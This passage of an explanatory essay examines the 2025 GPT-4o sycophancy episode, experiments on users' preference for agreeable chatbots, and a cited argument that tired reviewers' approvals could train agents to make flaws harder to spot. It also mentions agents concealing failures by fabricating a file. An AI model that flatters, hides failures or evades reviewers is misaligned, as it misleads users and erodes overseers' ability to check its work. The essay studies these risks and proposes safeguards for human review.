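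GPT-4o in ChatGPT mostly answered questions and did not take actions, but developers also use people's reactions to train and evaluate agents.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI first attributed the episode to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May it published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which named several causes.

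GPT-4o's training reward combined several signals that scored answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The April update changed how feedback, memory and newer data were used, among other things. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem, and that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI did not claim that user feedback alone caused the problem, and it published no comparison of models trained with and without each change.

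An invented example illustrates how changes that look harmless separately can fail together. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user reactions give them 0.5 and 0.9. User reactions start with 20% of the weight, and each of three changes adds ten percentage points:

| Changes made | Weight of user reactions | Candid answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward |
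|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| One | 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Two | 40% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Three | 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The candid answer earns more after any one or two changes, but flattery wins after all three.

OpenAI tested the combined update offline on fixed sets of tasks, and the results generally looked good. However, none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because the ratings had also become part of the reward, this test had the same weakness as Cursor's A/B test of Composer.

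Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had given the most useful warning but had no authority to stop the release.

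The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored that weekend, so it may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it.

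OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when A/B results are good.
- Tests before release include sycophancy.
- Hands-on testers' judgements count for more, and some updates first go to volunteers.
- Training gives more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.
- Release notes describe known limitations, even for small updates.

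The first three would have addressed the failure in April most directly. Neither explanation includes measurements of how well the new process works.

### Do people prefer a model that agrees with them?

Recent experiments support OpenAI's claim that users can reward agreeable answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people talked to a supportive or critical version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past.

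Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats and one of the other experiments, they also trusted the sycophantic model 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. After the live chats, they were 25% more convinced they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

The comparison may exaggerate the appeal of sycophancy because it had no neutral model. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the critical model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may simply have disliked being condemned. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts either, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified.

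In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not because its advice was better.

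In another of their experiments, 391 people rated the support they had received. The sycophantic model scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support and validation, but the two did not differ significantly on practical advice and new perspectives. A thumbs-up combines all these qualities into one signal. Developers would get better data by asking separately whether an answer was informative and whether it was pleasant.

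The researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People who used the sycophantic model consistently found their conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral model did, and they increasingly felt that it understood them. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction, because if the company only asks how satisfied people are with ChatGPT, the answers may still favour sycophancy after three weeks.

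### Accuracy under pressure and approval

In Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, received different instructions. The objective version was to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, two others were to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no such instructions. The researchers first tested all four without human participants:

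| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after repeated pushback | Told both sides of a conflict they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions, so only differences between versions are meaningful. All four versions were about equally accurate on neutral questions, but they differed in whether they kept to a correct answer when a simulated user argued for a wrong one.

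Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. The study does not show that participants preferred false answers, because they had not seen the accuracy results and the policy questions had no correct answers. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so participants may have objected to how it disagreed with them.

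Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust, so approval does not keep rising with sycophancy. But the ratings didn't fall noticeably either, so a developer who monitored only them would not have noticed that accuracy under pressure had dropped from 59.6% to 8.7%.

In a separate task, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, so a less candid assistant doesn't always lead to worse work. However, the emails were short and fairly easy, and a language model graded them.

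Some users notice flattery and dislike it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people trusted a chatbot less if they found it obsequious, but more if it seemed excited. Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines users' comments about ChatGPT and describes some people who stopped trusting its evaluations because it would validate any position, and others who welcomed the support. Ratings may therefore discourage obvious flattery but not uncritical agreement.

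These findings complicate the first link of the trust-usage-data loop, because trust and willingness to return can rise without any gain in reliability. The resulting data may then train the model to be more agreeable.

### When tired approvers train an agent

Something similar could happen to agents in the loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, where tired overseers' approvals train an agent to make plans that are easy to approve. Nobody has to intend this. It can happen whenever the developer measures approval but wants correct actions that somebody has properly checked. If an overseer refuses only plans in which they find a flaw, then

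share approved = 1 − share flawed × catch rate

A halved flaw rate and a halved catch rate therefore have exactly the same effect on approvals. The numbers below are invented and apply to 100 plans:

| Situation | Flawed plans | Catch rate | Plans approved | Flawed plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 80% | 84 | 4 |
| Agent makes half as many flawed plans | 10 | 80% | 92 | 2 |
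| Agent's flaws become harder to spot | 20 | 40% | 92 | 12 |
| Overseer is tired | 20 | 10% | 98 | 18 |

An agent trained on approvals would get the same reward in the second and third rows, although six times as many flawed plans go ahead in the third. A tired overseer also gives the agent less incentive to improve. With an 80% catch rate, halving the number of flawed plans raises the approval rate by eight percentage points, but with a 10% catch rate it raises it by only one.

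The loop has been argued for but not yet measured, though there is evidence for some of its parts: approval fatigue in the Claude Code study, flaws in the reward for Cursor's Composer, and agreeable answers in GPT-4o. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not obtain. None of this evidence shows that approvals from tired reviewers have made an agent's plans harder to check.

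To test that, a developer could train one copy of an agent on approvals from the start of reviewers' sessions and another on approvals from the end. Fresh reviewers would then examine plans with known flaws from both copies. If they caught a smaller share of the flaws in the second copy's plans, that would support the argument.

### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, while the user of an agent must decide whether to give it authority over a plan that may already be under way. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their evidence of lasting harm is weaker, since it includes developers' accounts of their own fatigue and a brain-activity study of essay writing, which is a different task. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt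 the agent more often than beginners do, which may be a sign of some adaptation.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and logs might also solve the problem, but they point out that explanations require attention, which a tired overseer lacks, and that a persuasive explanation can increase misplaced trust. No interface can make up for a shift that is too long. Automated checks avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than its testers did, though it lacked information that only the user had.

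Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that oversight will become unnecessary once training on human preferences makes agents reliably do what people want. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, that regulations require oversight now, and that people often prefer fluent and agreeable output. The GPT-4o update supports the last point. Developers can use preferences to help train an agent, but they need another way to check whether the preferred output is good.

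### Checking the quality of human feedback

Mitchell and colleagues propose safeguards drawn largely from research on other kinds of automation. They report no tests of these safeguards in deployed agents, and the evidence for each safeguard differs.

Planted errors measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, and a run of misses can trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research on this as a measure of screeners' performance. Anthropic's tester study shows that the method also works with permission prompts.

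An agent's plan can fail in more ways than a bag can contain a weapon, so reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors and still miss real ones. Small samples also give imprecise estimates of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches half of the planted errors, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 errors and about 10 with 100.

**Audits against independent outcomes** check whether approved work was good. The online shop could select 200 approved actions at random and find out a month later whether any had caused an outage, a complaint or a repair. Auditors can also compare the agent's summary with the raw log of what it did. OpenAI's experience and Naveed and Fain's results are good evidence that approval needs such a check, but they don't show how much harm an audit prevents. Audits take time, and some errors stay hidden for more than a month.

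**Tracking review time** is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. It is a warning sign if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if complicated plans get no more time than simple ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on AI-assisted decisions under time pressure and on doctors who receive repeated computer alerts. But a faster reviewer may just be more skilled, and planted errors could show whether the faster reviews were worse. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can wait before clicking instead of reading more. Managers could also use the records for surveillance or to judge employees' performance, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

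**Separating the approver from those who benefit** removes a reason to approve. A developer who wants to finish a task has an interest in approving the agent's work, and a company that wants a popular model has an interest in releasing it. The case for separation rests mainly on these incentives and on research into what makes oversight effective, not on a trial with agents. A separate approver may know less about the job, so the shop could have the engineer who knows the servers explain the request and leave the decision to someone whose performance targets don't depend on finishing the job.
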